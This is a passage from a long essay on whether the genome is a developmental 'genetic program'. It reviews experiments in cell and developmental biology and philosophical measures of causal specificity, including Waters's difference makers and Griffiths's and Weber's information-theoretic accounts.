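*Paramecium* is a single-celled organism that swims by beating thousands of short hairs called cilia. Each cilium grows from a basal body, a small structure in the cell's surface. A cell has more than 4,000 basal bodies in about 70 rows from front to back, and all of them normally face the same way.

Some *Paramecium* cells that swim with a twist have one or more rows of cilia facing backward, and their descendants inherit both traits. Beisson and Sonneborn (1965), in *Cytoplasmic Inheritance of the Organization of the Cell Cortex in Paramecium Aurelia*, reported that grafting a small piece of the cell surface back to front was enough to start the reversal. The reversed segments lengthened over the next two or three divisions, and some descendants had complete reversed rows, which persisted in their lines for hundreds of divisions.

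Mating in *Paramecium* makes it possible to test whether a gene causes the reversal. Two mating cells exchange nuclei and part with identical nuclear genes, but each keeps its own surface. If a gene caused the reversal, both lines of descendants should be alike. But the reversal stayed with the cells that inherited the altered surface. *Origins of cellular geometry* explains that a new basal body always forms at a particular angle to an existing one, so those added to a backward row also face backward. Biologists once suspected that basal bodies might carry their own DNA, but later work ruled this out.

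The genome therefore does not by itself fix which way a row faces, since the same DNA, making the same proteins, can maintain either arrangement indefinitely. *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith II* concludes more generally that a cell's architecture does not correspond one-to-one with its genotype. This is a clearer case than Moss's membranes because the experimenters changed the inherited structure without changing the DNA.

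Having five backward rows is also a small change, and it does not alter whatever makes the cell a *Paramecium*. The best examples also come from a narrow group of organisms, though researchers have produced reversed rows in a relative, *Tetrahymena*. *Paramecium* is unusually well suited to passing on an arrangement because it keeps nearly all its surface structures when it divides and builds new ones beside them. In some other organisms, basal bodies can form without an existing one nearby. An embryo that builds most of its structures afresh may rely less on this kind of inheritance.

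### Eyes on a fly's legs

The best-known experiment on the other side is from Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel. Flies with a defective *eyeless* gene have small eyes or none. *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene in Drosophila* (1995), by Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Gehring, describes how they gave fruit flies an extra copy of the gene that became active in parts of the larva that normally form wings, legs and antennae. Eyes grew there, with the usual facets and a full set of light-receptor cells. The three researchers called *eyeless* the master control gene for building an eye.

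Turning on *eyeless* in a fly's leg was enough to start the whole process of eye development there, much as a call starts a subroutine. Morgan could not have inferred this from his crosses, because a gene whose absence spoils an eye might be only one of many things an eye needs. The result suggests that at least some of development is organized as Jacob and Monod hoped, with one switch acting on other switches.

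The same paper reported a result that counts against reading the gene as a plan. The mouse has a very similar gene, and a fly that made the mouse protein in the wrong places also grew extra eyes, but they were fly eyes. The features that distinguish a fly's compound eye from a mouse's eye must therefore come from the fly's other genes and its tissues. The researchers estimated that more than 2,500 genes take part in making the eye.

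Calling *eyeless* a "master" gene also turned out to be a little misleading. Several genes that it normally helps to activate, including *eyes absent* and *dachshund*, can also produce misplaced eyes, and they influence *eyeless* in turn. Only some parts of a larva respond to *eyeless*, because the cells also need suitable signals from their neighbors. In some fly tissues, activating the gene is sufficient to produce an eye. But the rest of the fly's genome was present throughout, so the experiment does not show whether the genome as a whole directs the eye's development or supplies parts and switches to cells that are already organized.

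### Rats raised by attentive mothers

Rat mothers differ in how much they lick and groom their pups during the first week after birth, and in how they arch their backs to nurse them. The pups of more attentive mothers grow up less fearful and release less stress hormone when alarmed. To find out why, Weaver (2004), in *Epigenetic programming by maternal behavior*, studied a gene for a receptor that detects the hormone. These receptors in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, help shut off the stress response, so a rat with more of them calms down sooner.

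The groups differed in methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA that leaves the order of its bases unchanged. One tag sits near the receptor gene, at the site where an activating protein attaches. This tag was always present in the adult offspring of inattentive mothers but rare in those of attentive mothers. About three times as much of the activating protein attached to the gene in the offspring of attentive mothers.

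To separate upbringing from inheritance, Weaver's group moved pups to other mothers within 12 hours of birth. Whether a pup had the tag depended on the mother that raised it rather than its birth mother. The timing also fits an effect of upbringing. Pups of both kinds of mother lacked the tag just before birth and had it a day later. By the sixth day the well-groomed pups had mostly lost it, and the difference between the groups was still there at 90 days.

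The group then infused a drug that loosens the packing of DNA into the brains of adult rats every day for a week. In the offspring of inattentive mothers, the tags decreased, the receptors increased, and the hormone response to 20 minutes of restraint fell to the level of the other rats. This is good evidence that the early effect is reversible, but weaker evidence that this one tag is responsible, because the drug also removed tags that grooming had not affected.

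The samples were small, with four or five animals per group for the methylation results and ten for the stress test. Weaver and his colleagues also acknowledged that they did not know how grooming removes the tag or exactly how the chemical changes cause one another. Later results are mixed. According to *Epigenetic alterations following early postnatal stress*, one group found no difference in methylation at the same stretch of DNA in rats separated from their mothers, though it used a different strain and a different form of stress. *The long-term impact of adverse caregiving environments on epigenetic modifications and telomeres* mentions a follow-up in which most of the methylation was within the receptor gene, not in the region that controls it.

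Even if the original result is right, it weakens Mayr's position less than people sometimes suppose. It would show that a mother's behavior can alter for life which genes her offspring use, so a pup's DNA sequence alone does not fix its temperament. But Mayr's open programs were supposed to take in experience, and the rats could have such a program. Weaver's group suggested that selection may have shaped pups to use their mother's care as a forecast of the world they will live in. A critic can fairly reply that if defenders treat every sensitivity to the surroundings as an input to the program, no experiment of this kind could be evidence against it.

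### Carp nuclei in goldfish eggs

Cloning across species comes closer to the test of moving a program to another machine. In *Cytoplasmic Impact on Cross-Genus Cloned Fish Derived from Transgenic Common Carp*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2005) replaced the nuclei of goldfish eggs with nuclei from common carp and produced seven cloned fish. The carp carried an added marker gene, and the clones' nuclear DNA came only from the carp.

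Vertebrae develop from somites, blocks of tissue that form one after another along an embryo's back. In the clones, somites formed at the times and in the number typical of goldfish, and the effect lasted. Science News' *Cytoplasm affects embryonic development* reports that the clones had 26 to 28 vertebrae, as goldfish do, while an ordinary carp has 33 to 36.

| Fish | Nuclear DNA | Egg | Vertebrae |
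|---|---|---|---|
| Common carp | carp | carp | 33–36 |
| Clone | carp | goldfish | 26–28 |
| Goldfish | goldfish | goldfish | 26–28 |

Seven fish is a small sample, but the two ranges do not overlap. Carp DNA in the nucleus is evidently not enough to produce a carp's backbone. This gives critics of the genetic program a very direct example of the egg causing a difference that people would normally attribute to the species' genes.

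It is less clear what in the egg was responsible. Science News suggested the mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy from food, which have a little DNA of their own. The carp's mitochondrial DNA had disappeared from the clones as they developed, leaving the goldfish's. If that DNA set the number of vertebrae, the result would show the effect of a neglected part of the genome. But the egg also contained goldfish RNA and proteins, which could have affected the timing of the somites directly. Breeding from a female clone might help decide between these explanations. Her eggs would contain RNA made from carp genes but still have goldfish mitochondria, so offspring with a carp's backbone would suggest that the goldfish RNA and proteins in the original egg were responsible.

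A defender of the genetic program could again credit the mother's genes, but would then be conceding that the program in the embryo's own nucleus was incomplete.

These clones were also unusual in surviving. Sun's *Cross-species cloning* (2013) reports that most embryos with a nucleus and egg from different species die early because the two are incompatible. Sun also compared crosses between zebrafish and the Chinese rare minnow, with the mother from a different species in each cross. The embryos had the same mixture of nuclear genes but differed in how well they developed. Of about 3,000 gene fragments, 12 were more active in one cross than in the other, and 12 were less active. The egg thus had a detectable influence on only a few of the genes that the method could measure, which may be why the crosses developed as far as they did. If eggs can use only the nuclei of closely related species,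 they are unlike a general-purpose computer, which can run programs from many sources.

### Bacteria with another species' genome

Bacterial cells given the genome of another species have produced colonies with that species' traits. Carole Lartigue and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute extracted the whole genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, removed nearly all its protein and added it to cells of a related species, *Mycoplasma capricolum* (*Genome Transplantation in Bacteria*, 2007). The donor genome included an antibiotic resistance gene, so the researchers could use the antibiotic to kill cells without it. Only about one recipient cell in 150,000 gave rise to a surviving colony. These colonies had no detectable *M. capricolum* DNA, and by several measures, including the proteins they made, they had become *M. mycoides*.

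Three years later Daniel Gibson and colleagues at the same institute repeated the transplant with a genome they had made. *Creation of a Bacterial Cell Controlled by a Chemically Synthesized Genome* (2010) describes how they designed a version of the *M. mycoides* sequence on a computer, ordered it in 1,078 pieces and joined the pieces inside yeast cells. The finished genome had about 1.08 million bases. One earlier attempt had failed because a single base was missing from an essential gene. After they corrected the error, the synthetic genome produced colonies of cells that grew and divided.

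Replacing a cell's genome with that of another species gives much better evidence for the program than a gene that changes one feature, such as an eye. The new genome supplied templates for the proteins that copy and use DNA, so the recipient cell gradually replaced its own machinery with that of the other species, as if the new tape in the payroll comparison had replaced most of the computer.

But the DNA needed the machinery of a living cell to have any effect, and the kind of cell mattered. The two species are close relatives, and later transplants from more distant species worked less well or not at all. The experiment therefore shows that the genome is enough to produce the differences between these two bacteria, but not that it would be enough in any cell.

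Gibson's group anticipated the objection that the recipient's cytoplasm was responsible for the result. They pointed out that by the time a transplanted cell has grown into a colony, it has divided more than 30 times, and its descendants are very unlikely to contain any protein molecule from the original recipient. The arrangement of those molecules could still have persisted, however. The backward rows in *Paramecium* outlasted the molecules that first composed them because each new structure took its direction from the one before. If *Mycoplasma* has such a pattern, it could have survived the transplant unnoticed, especially as the donor and recipient species may arrange their membranes in much the same way.

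Growing by division may also explain why the bacteria ended up resembling the DNA donor while the carp did not, at least in its backbone. Bacteria have many generations in which to replace the cell contents they started with. A fish embryo sets its number of somites once, early on, while the egg's supplies are still having an effect. Mayr's claim was mainly about embryos, and bacteria have no process like the development of a turtle from an egg.

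### Genetically identical animals that differ

Lewontin had pointed to the unequal left and right sides of fruit flies as evidence that chance affects development. Differences between genetically identical animals provide similar evidence. The marbled crayfish is an all-female species that reproduces without mating, so a mother's offspring are genetic copies of her. *Production of different phenotypes from the same genotype in the same environment by developmental variation* (2008), by Günter Vogt and colleagues, describes such offspring raised under the same conditions. Each had its own pattern of markings, and they also differed in growth, lifespan and behavior. Some of these differences may have arisen because the animals treated one another differently, as when a larger crayfish keeps a smaller one from food, but this is much less likely to explain the markings.

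An experiment on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* showed how embryos with the same DNA can develop differently at the same temperature. Normally a gene called *skn-1* starts a chain of gene activity that ends by switching on *elt-2*, which commits certain cells to forming the gut. In worms with certain defects in *skn-1*, some embryos make gut cells and others do not. Arjun Raj and colleagues (2010), in *Variability in gene expression underlies incomplete penetrance*, made individual RNA molecules glow under a microscope and counted them. The mutants varied widely in how much RNA they made from *end-1*, a gene in the middle of the chain. Embryos that made enough of it switched *elt-2* fully on, while the others left it off.

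The difference between a mutant with a gut and a sibling without one is therefore not in the DNA, so no one could predict it from the sequence. *Biophysics and systems biology* argues that such randomness rules out a genetic program, because a program in the DNA would have to be a determinate process. That requirement is too strict, for the same reason that Lewontin's uneven flies did not rule out a program. Normal worms reliably form a gut because several genes with overlapping effects keep the chain above the threshold. The same paper reports that 80 percent of gene deletions in yeast have no obvious effect, but 97 percent affect growth under stress. The genome helps make the outcome reliable in these examples, but this does not mean that it contains a description of the outcome.

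### A sea urchin embryo in a computer

Eric Davidson, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, defined an animal's development as the running of a "genetic program" for building a member of its species (quoted in Nicholson). He thought that biologists could find the program's instructions. For decades his laboratory disabled genes in sea urchin embryos, one by one, to find out which genes switch others on or off. The resulting gene regulatory network covered the cells that form the gut, the skeleton and some other internal tissues.

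Peter, Faure and Davidson (2012), in *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development*, tested whether this network was complete enough to work. They turned about 50 regulatory genes and their connections into a Boolean model, in which each gene is either on or off and a logical rule sets its next state. One part of the real network, leaving out proteins present in all the cells, looks like this:

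*hesC*(*t* + *τ*) = NOT *pmar1*(*t*)

*delta*(*t* + *τ*) = NOT *hesC*(*t*)

Here *t* is the time and *τ* is the delay before one gene's product affects the next gene. The gene *pmar1* is active only in a few cells at the bottom of the embryo. There it shuts off *hesC*, which would otherwise shut off *delta*, so only those cells make the Delta protein at that stage. Delta signals the cells touching them to switch on some of their own genes, and the process continues.

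The model computed the state of the genes for every hour up to gastrulation, when the gut begins to fold inward about 30 hours after fertilization. Davidson (2014), in *Brief Notes on the Meaning of a Genomic Control System*, wrote that the model predicted where every gene would be active and, with few exceptions, when. He called its performance "automaton-like". Peter and colleagues concluded that the genome's regulatory code was enough to explain this part of development.

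The result is impressive because a network with even a few missing connections would probably have gone wrong within hours. However, the rules came from experiments on the same embryo whose normal development they were then used to predict, which weakens the test. Predicting the effects of experimental changes to the embryo is a harder test. According to *Qualitative Dynamical Modelling Can Formally Explain Mesoderm Specification*, the sea urchin model reproduced the effects of three genetic changes. The paper's own model, a similar one of four tissues in the fruit fly embryo, did so for more than twenty mutants.

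Researchers working on *Ciona*, a sea squirt, have since predicted new results as well. In *A digital twin reproducing gene regulatory network dynamics of early Ciona embryos*, they predicted from a logical rule for the gene *Nodal* that a 16-cell embryo, which normally does not use the gene, would turn it on in its upper half if placed in seawater containing a certain signaling protein, and an experiment confirmed this.

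But Peter and colleagues also had to supply their model with the arrangement of the embryo's cells at each stage and the speed at which gene products act. The arrangement matters because Delta affects only neighboring cells. A real embryo produces its own arrangement by dividing and changing shape, which involves physical forces as well as genes. Work on *Ciona* also requires the arrangement as an input. *A Boolean Function for Neural Induction* used measured shapes of 32-cell embryos to work out which signals each cell would receive. The sea urchin's chain of rules also depends on a starting condition in the egg, where proteins are already unevenly distributed and cause *pmar1* to come on at the bottom of the embryo.

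The network alone therefore cannot produce even the pattern of gene activity, unless "genomic regulatory code" includes the shape of the embryo. In *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis*, Deichmann (2023) defends Davidson's approach as a causal explanation but agrees that it neglected tissue mechanics and treated quantities too simply.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that the genome directs something. Stretches of DNA near each gene do determine how it responds to a given combination of proteins, and a biologist can write that response as an instruction. The model's rules specify which gene turns on next, given the genes that are on now and the cells nearby. None of them describes a gut or a swimming larva, so the model doesn't contain Mayr's blueprint of the goal, and it works just as well without one. If development works this way,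 DNA can control much of it without specifying a goal.

### Embryos without eggs, and predictions from sequence

Embryo models grown from stem cells let researchers study development without an egg. In 2022, laboratories led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz and Jacob Hanna combined mouse embryonic stem cells with related cells that could form the supporting tissues around an embryo. Some of the mixtures grew into structures resembling mouse embryos eight and a half days after fertilization, with a beating heart and the beginnings of a brain. Most attempts failed, and in Hanna's experiments only about 50 of 10,000 clusters developed properly.

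In *Self-organization of mouse embryonic stem cells into reproducible pre-gastrulation embryo models via CRISPRa programming*, Gerrald Lodewijk and colleagues (2025) described an experiment that began with stem cells alone. They used a modified gene-editing tool to turn on two regulatory stretches of DNA, near the genes *Gata6* and *Cdx2*, without altering the sequence. The treated cells moved and sorted themselves into an arrangement much like that of a mouse embryo shortly before gastrulation.

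These results are a problem for the view that the program is spread through the particular layout of the fertilized egg, at least in mice, because cells that never had that layout can produce something very like an embryo. They are almost as much of a problem for Mayr's view. The stem cells had the same complete mouse genome throughout, but they would have remained a colony of stem cells if nobody had changed which genes were active and which cells were together. The DNA was therefore not sufficient for the embryo-like form. The researchers also started with living mouse cells, which had all the membranes and machinery that Moss had in mind.

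Biologists often call such behavior self-organization and contrast it with control by the genome. Deichmann traces the idea to the mathematician Alan Turing, who showed in 1952 that two chemicals reacting and spreading through a uniform tissue can form a regular pattern without any map of where its parts should go. The evenly spaced stripes of gene activity in fruit fly embryos seemed an ideal example. In 1989, however, Michael Akam reviewed the evidence and found that the fly probably makes them "inelegantly", with separate instructions for the position of each stripe. So researchers have to establish case by case how a pattern forms. In the mouse models both descriptions seem right, because two stretches of DNA started the process and the cells then arranged one another.

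Predictions from DNA sequence have also improved considerably. AlphaGenome, a neural network that Žiga Avsec and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, takes up to a million bases of human or mouse DNA. It predicts how active the genes in that stretch will be in many kinds of cell, and how changing a single base would alter that activity. On most of its developers' tests, it did at least as well as earlier models built for one kind of prediction.

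This is evidence that the sequence contains much of the information that affects gene activity in a given type of cell. But researchers trained the network on measurements from existing liver cells, nerve cells and other types, and users must specify which type a prediction is for. The network does not predict from the sequence that an embryo will have a liver, or where the liver will form. AlphaGenome computes what DNA does in cell types that are already given, whereas the molecular biologist at the Darwin centenary had imagined computing a whole organism from its DNA.

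## Measuring how much control genes have, since 2000

Proponents of the parity thesis argued that there is no principled basis for saying that genes direct development while its other causes do not. The best reply is that causes can all be necessary for a result and still give different kinds of control over it. This reply doesn't use the concepts of program or information.

A radio, for example, has an on switch and a tuning dial. The switch determines whether the radio plays, and the dial determines which of dozens of stations it plays. The position of the dial explains why the radio is playing a symphony and not the football results, even though switching the radio off would stop the symphony. If genes are like the dial, and most other causes of development are like the switch, biologists have a good reason to treat genes as special, whether or not DNA contains a program.

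### Causes and interventions

To turn this comparison into an argument, philosophers needed an account of causation that allows for such differences. Many used the interventionist account from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this account, *X* is a cause of *Y* if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention that changed *X* would change *Y*. The intervention doesn't have to be feasible, but it must not affect *Y* except through *X*. Warming the sand around turtle eggs affects the hatchlings' sex, so temperature is a cause of their sex. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain, so barometers do not cause storms.

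By itself, this test does not distinguish genes from many other causes. A cell would stop making a protein if it lost the protein's gene, its supply of amino acids, or the polymerase that copies DNA into RNA. All three count as causes of the protein, so any difference between them must lie in how the protein depends on each.

### Causes that actually vary

People don't cite oxygen as the cause of a house fire, because the houses that didn't burn had oxygen too. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) argued that this choice reflects a real difference between causes, not just what interests people. He called a cause an actual difference maker if it varies within some population and its variation accounts for at least some of the variation in the effect. It is *the* actual difference maker if it accounts for all of that variation, so that the effect would be the same in every individual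 if the cause were. A cause that would change the effect if it varied, but does not vary in that population, is only a potential difference maker.

A bacterium makes thousands of different proteins with the same polymerase and protein-making machinery. Waters therefore concluded that DNA is the actual difference maker for the sequences of the cell's RNA, and that this RNA is the actual difference maker for the sequences of its proteins. In animals, plants and fungi, DNA is not the only actual difference maker. In alternative splicing, their cells often cut an RNA copy of a gene into segments and join only some of them, so one gene can yield several proteins.

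Actual difference makers are not always genes. Among the eggs on a turtle beach, sand temperature, not DNA, is an actual difference maker for sex. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepted that researchers may sometimes be justified in focusing on genes but denied that Waters had overcome the parity thesis. This seems right, because Waters's definition picks out whatever varies in the chosen population, and that may differ from one population to another.

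The philosopher Ulrich Stegmann raised another difficulty, using an experiment that helped biologists work out the genetic code. Heinrich Matthaei and Marshall Nirenberg added an artificial RNA containing only one kind of base to an extract of cells, which then made a protein. Because the RNA's sequence did not vary, the sequence was not an actual difference maker, yet biologists describe the RNA's role as they would describe it in living cells. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* replies that Waters also counted laboratory populations as actual populations. If the population includes test tubes with other RNAs, the sequence does vary. This saves Waters's account, but it makes the RNA's status as an actual difference maker depend on which tubes one counts.

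### Dials and switches

In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) considered how an effect would change across the possible settings of its cause, whether or not they occur. He called a cause specific if it has many possible states that lead, more or less one to one, to many different states of the effect. He adapted the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who had used a similar relation, called influence, to define causation.

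DNA is a very specific cause of a protein's sequence, just as a tuning dial is a very specific cause of what a radio plays. The match between DNA and protein sequences is not quite one to one, because several triplets of bases can stand for the same amino acid. *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* contrasts DNA with polymerase, which affects whether a cell makes a protein and how fast, but cannot be used to alter the protein's sequence.

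Causes can be more or less specific, so a biologist can deny that only genes carry information without treating all causes as equal. Splicing factors, the molecules that control which segments of RNA a cell joins, rank between polymerase and DNA in specificity, or possibly above DNA.

### Specificity in bits

Paul Griffiths, one of the founders of developmental systems theory, helped to turn specificity into a number. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, defined it as the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting effect:

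*I*(*Ĉ*;*E*) = *H*(*E*) − *H*(*E*|*Ĉ*)

*C* is the cause and *E* is the effect. As in the mathematics behind the parity argument, *H*(*E*) is the uncertainty about the effect, in bits, and *H*(*E*|*Ĉ*) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the cause. The hat is new, and means that someone sets the cause at random by an intervention and does not merely observe it. If the effect's possible states *e* have probabilities *p*(*e*), then

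*H*(*E*) = −Σ *p*(*e*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*e*),

where the sum runs over all the states. For *n* equally likely states, this comes to log<sub>2</sub> *n*.

When two things vary together without one causing the other, observing one can give different results from setting it. A barometer's reading carries information about the weather, but not if someone has set it by hand. Simoes (2024) makes the same general point about hidden common causes and describes related machine learning work on "causal information gain" inspired by Griffiths and colleagues.

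Suppose a gene has four variants, each of which produces a different protein. If someone chooses a variant at random, with equal probabilities, the uncertainty about the protein is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. Knowing the variant removes all of this uncertainty, so the DNA has a specificity of 2 bits. Now suppose the DNA stays the same, and someone supplies or removes the polymerase with equal probability. The cell either makes the protein or does not, so the polymerase has a specificity of 1 bit. If splicing factors determine which of eight equally likely products a single gene produces, their specificity is log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits, more than that of the DNA.

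This ranking depends on how much variation the example includes. All the nerve cells in one animal have essentially the same DNA and a working polymerase, so among these cells neither the DNA nor the polymerase carries any information about which protein a cell makes. Over many generations, though, the gene might have 1,024 variants instead of four, each with its own product.

| Cause | Original example | Nerve cells of one animal | With 1,024 DNA variants |
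|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 2 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Polymerase | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Splicing factors | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

Specificity also depends on how probable each product is. If the splicing factors produced one of the eight products 93 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent, their specificity would fall from 3 bits to about 0.56 bits. Griffiths and colleagues therefore insist that a cause has no definite specificity until someone assigns probabilities to its states.

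They also applied the measure to real genes. The fruit fly gene *Dscam* codes for a protein on the surface of nerve cells. The gene contains four sets of alternative segments, with 12, 48, 33 and 2 members, and splicing selects one from each set. That allows 38,016 different products, or about 15.2 bits if all are equally likely. The DNA is the same throughout the fly's brain, so its specificity there is 0. In other examples, the values for splicing and DNA are much closer. In one class of vertebrate proteins that help cells stick together, about 100 genes can each yield some 150 products, which gives 7.2 bits for splicing and 6.6 for DNA.

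### Which variation to count

The philosopher Marcel Weber thought that the measure could nevertheless justify the special attention biologists give to DNA. In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, he pointed out that the *Dscam* figure is supposed to describe actual variation but assumes that all the products are equally common. Griffiths and colleagues had no data on the real frequencies. Weber also thought that figures for actual variation would differ so much between populations that systematic comparisons would be difficult.

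Counting every possible change to a cause creates a different problem, because it would make transfer RNAs about as specific as the gene, although biologists regard them as part of the machinery. When a cell makes a protein, these small molecules bring the amino acids, and each recognizes certain triplets of bases. If someone could replace the transfer RNAs at every step, the same RNA copy of a gene could yield any protein of a given length.

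Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, proposed counting only biologically normal interventions, meaning changes that natural processes could bring about and that the organism could survive. Many mutations in a gene qualify, but a permanent change in the transfer RNAs does not, because it would alter proteins throughout the cell and kill it. Replacing the transfer RNAs while the cell makes one protein and then restoring the old ones might do no harm, but no natural process does this.

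Weber then compared DNA with the splicing of *Dscam*. For a protein of 333 amino acids, about average in length, there are 20<sup>333</sup> possible sequences, or about 1,439 bits. Most of these will never exist, so he also considered a much smaller range, the proteins that could result from two mutations within a few generations. There are 333 × 332 / 2 pairs of sites, and he allowed any of 20 amino acids at each site:

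log<sub>2</sub>(55,278 × 20<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 24.4 bits

This is well above 15.2. The figure is somewhat too high, because changing a single base can turn an amino acid into only a few of the others. But allowing just six new amino acids at each site still gives about 21 bits.

Weber also treats all the variants as equally likely, which is a more serious problem. In humans, a gene of this length acquires a new mutation in roughly one of every 100,000 copies per generation. If Weber weighted the unchanged sequence and its possible mutants by their real probabilities over a few generations, the DNA's specificity would be a tiny fraction of a bit. He can reply that he is measuring what mutations could do, not what they usually do. Measuring that is reasonable, but it is not obvious why it should matter more than the splicing that distinguishes cells in a fly's brain every day.

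Griffiths and colleagues had also argued that evolution can change the splicing machinery, so its normal range is larger than anyone observes in a living population. Weber answered that splicing enzymes recognize particular signals in the RNA. If the enzymes changed but the gene did not, the RNA would usually lack the signals they needed, and they would splice nothing. This limits how much extra variation the machinery could produce, though Weber allows that enzymes that occasionally cut at the wrong place could add a little.

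Which range to use depends on what a biologist wants to explain. Inherited variation in DNA belongs in a comparison of two families of flies, but mostly not in a comparison of two nerve cells in the same fly, because both cells inherited the same DNA from the fertilized egg. Ernst Mayr introduced the genetic program partly to explain how one egg becomes an animal with many kinds of cell, so the comparisons in which DNA has by far the highest specificity are not the ones most relevant to his claim. Once a biologist has chosen the question, the facts determine the answer. *Causal selection in context* (2025) likewise describes philosophers as looking for features of causes that explain why scientists emphasize them, while accepting that scientists' interests partly influence the choice.

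Using Weber's criterion to defend Mayr raises a further problem. To decide which interventions are normal, a biologist must already know what counts as an organism's normal functioning, and Weber acknowledges that this brings teleology into causal explanation. This is not a serious drawback if the aim is to decide which causes to mention. But Mayr wanted the role of genes to explain an organism's goals, and a criterion that relies on normal functioning would make that explanation circular.

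### Which effect to count

The examples so far concern the sequence of a protein. The philosopher Frédérique Théry objected to Weber that the parity thesis is about the development of the whole organism. Weber answered that making proteins is part of development, so if genes have a special role in making proteins, they have a special role in development. That is true but doesn't show how far the role extends. If each of the more than 2,000 known variants of *CFTR*, the cystic fibrosis gene, gave a different protein, and all were equally likely, they would carry about 11 bits of information about the protein but at most 1 bit about whether a child has the disease.

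Some genes have finely graded effects on the body. The gene for Huntington's disease contains a repeated triplet of bases, and people with more repeats tend to fall ill earlier. In *Just How Messy Is the World?*, Baxter uses this disease to argue that Waters and Weber were too modest in holding that coding genes explain only the sequences of RNA and proteins. She is right that coding genes can also help explain some traits, but how much they explain has to be established for each trait.

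The choice of effect also changes how to interpret *eyeless*, the gene that can start an eye on a fruit fly's leg. Turning it on has a dramatic result, but a switch with two settings can carry at most 1 bit. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, used the measure to explore biologists' distinction between permissive causes, which merely set off a complex process, and instructive causes, which help determine which of several things happens. By this standard, switching on *eyeless* in a suitable tissue looks permissive, since the kind of eye that forms depends on the rest of the fly.

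Even with the cause and the effect fixed, "specificity" can mean either how much a cause can do or whether each effect has its own cause. In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, Bourrat argues that existing measures mostly capture the first and miss the second. Suppose four DNA variants each lead to a different protein, so that the DNA carries 2 bits of information about the protein. If there are instead 16 variants, with four leading to each protein, the DNA still carries 2 bits, but the protein is no longer enough to identify the variant that produced it. Bourrat's alternative measure also counts the uncertainty about the cause that remains when the effect is known, which is 0 bits for the four variants and 2 bits for the 16.

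Developmental biologists who measure information tend to ask other questions. In fruit fly embryos, they measure positional information, which is how precisely the activity of certain genes in a cell indicates where the cell is. Love reports in *Positional Information and the Measurement of Specificity* that these biologists are not trying to compare how much information genes and other causes contain.

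### Giving up the program without accepting parity

Years earlier, Weber (2005) had argued in *Genes, Causation and Intentionality* that one can reject the genetic program without accepting the stronger form of parity. He held that a part of a machine is a program only in relation to someone who uses the machine for a purpose. John Maynard Smith had pointed out that a computer program produced by artificial selection may be indistinguishable from one that a person wrote, so natural selection might produce programs too. Weber replied that a person still wrote the artificial selection procedure, whereas nobody wrote natural selection. On this view, whether something is a program depends on its origin, which Mayr had called irrelevant. Weber admits that he has not ruled out a definition of "program" that doesn't require a user.

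He also considered whether genes might carry information the way a sentence does, by being about something and capable of being wrong. According to one philosophical theory, a state has such content if its biological function is to make a mechanism respond appropriately to conditions in the environment. The repressor on the lac operon fits this theory surprisingly well, since its attachment to the DNA could mean that there is no lactose. But many genes make the same protein whatever the conditions, so the theory does not apply to genes in general.

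Setting aside programs and information of this kind, Weber distinguished two versions of parity. Strong parity is the claim that genes have the same causal relations as other developmental resources. He considered this plainly false, because the sequence of a gene determines the sequence of a protein and not the other way round, and because cells copy changes in DNA across many generations. Weak parity is the claim that genes belong to the same category of causes as everything else. Weber accepted this, but as a consequence of physicalism, the view that everything is physical, which rules out a special category of master causes whatever biologists discover about genes.

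Weber went too far when he denied that structures like membranes and centrioles can pass on changes. *Paramecium* passes on reversed rows of basal bodies, which are very similar to centrioles. His claim that DNA is the main replicator is better supported, since DNA can pass on vastly more kinds of change.

Developmental systems theorists could answer that they never held strong parity, since Griffiths and Knight had already granted that DNA differs from other causes. In 2006 Karola Stotz, who later worked on the measure with Griffiths, described specificity as distributed between DNA and the factors that process its RNA. Griffiths and colleagues also asked that any test of relevance be "rigorously enforced" for genetic and non-genetic causes alike. This makes parity a rule for comparing causes fairly, which doesn't imply that they will always prove equal. Weber accepts the rule and proposes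 a continuum of specificity to replace the old division between informed and uninformed causes. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which comparisons matter, and the theorists' case is strongest for differences that arise within a single embryo.

### Control without an instruction or a goal

Specificity measures how much control a cause has over an effect, given a range of variation and its probabilities. But even if DNA had the highest specificity in every comparison, that would not show that DNA contains instructions. In the payroll comparison, the program contains the instructions but carries no bits about the paychecks, because it does not vary, while the tape of hours carries many.

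The measure also cannot identify a goal. It treats a mutation that ruins a protein the same as one that improves it, since both change the result. Goal-directedness often involves results that stay the same when conditions change. An amphibian's limb bud can still make a normal leg after an experimenter scrambles its cells, so their arrangement carries close to 0 bits about the leg. But a low number does not indicate a goal either, since a marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and its starting point carries 0 bits about where it ends up.

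## Newer ideas of what a genetic program could be, 1997 to 2026

We can know how many bits of control a gene has over a protein without knowing what kind of thing a genome is. Mayr, Jacob and Monod took their idea of a program from the computers of around 1960, and many of their critics assumed the same kind of program when they argued against them. From the 1990s on, a few philosophers and biologists asked whether the genome might be a program in some other sense, or whether a different idea from computing would suit it better.

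### Computing an embryo from its molecules

In 1994 Lewis Wolpert asked whether the egg is computable, meaning whether someone who knew its whole DNA sequence and the location of every protein and RNA molecule in it could predict how the embryo would develop. He thought it might be feasible. He was assuming much more initial information than the molecular biologist at the Darwin centenary, who had wanted to compute an organism from its DNA alone.

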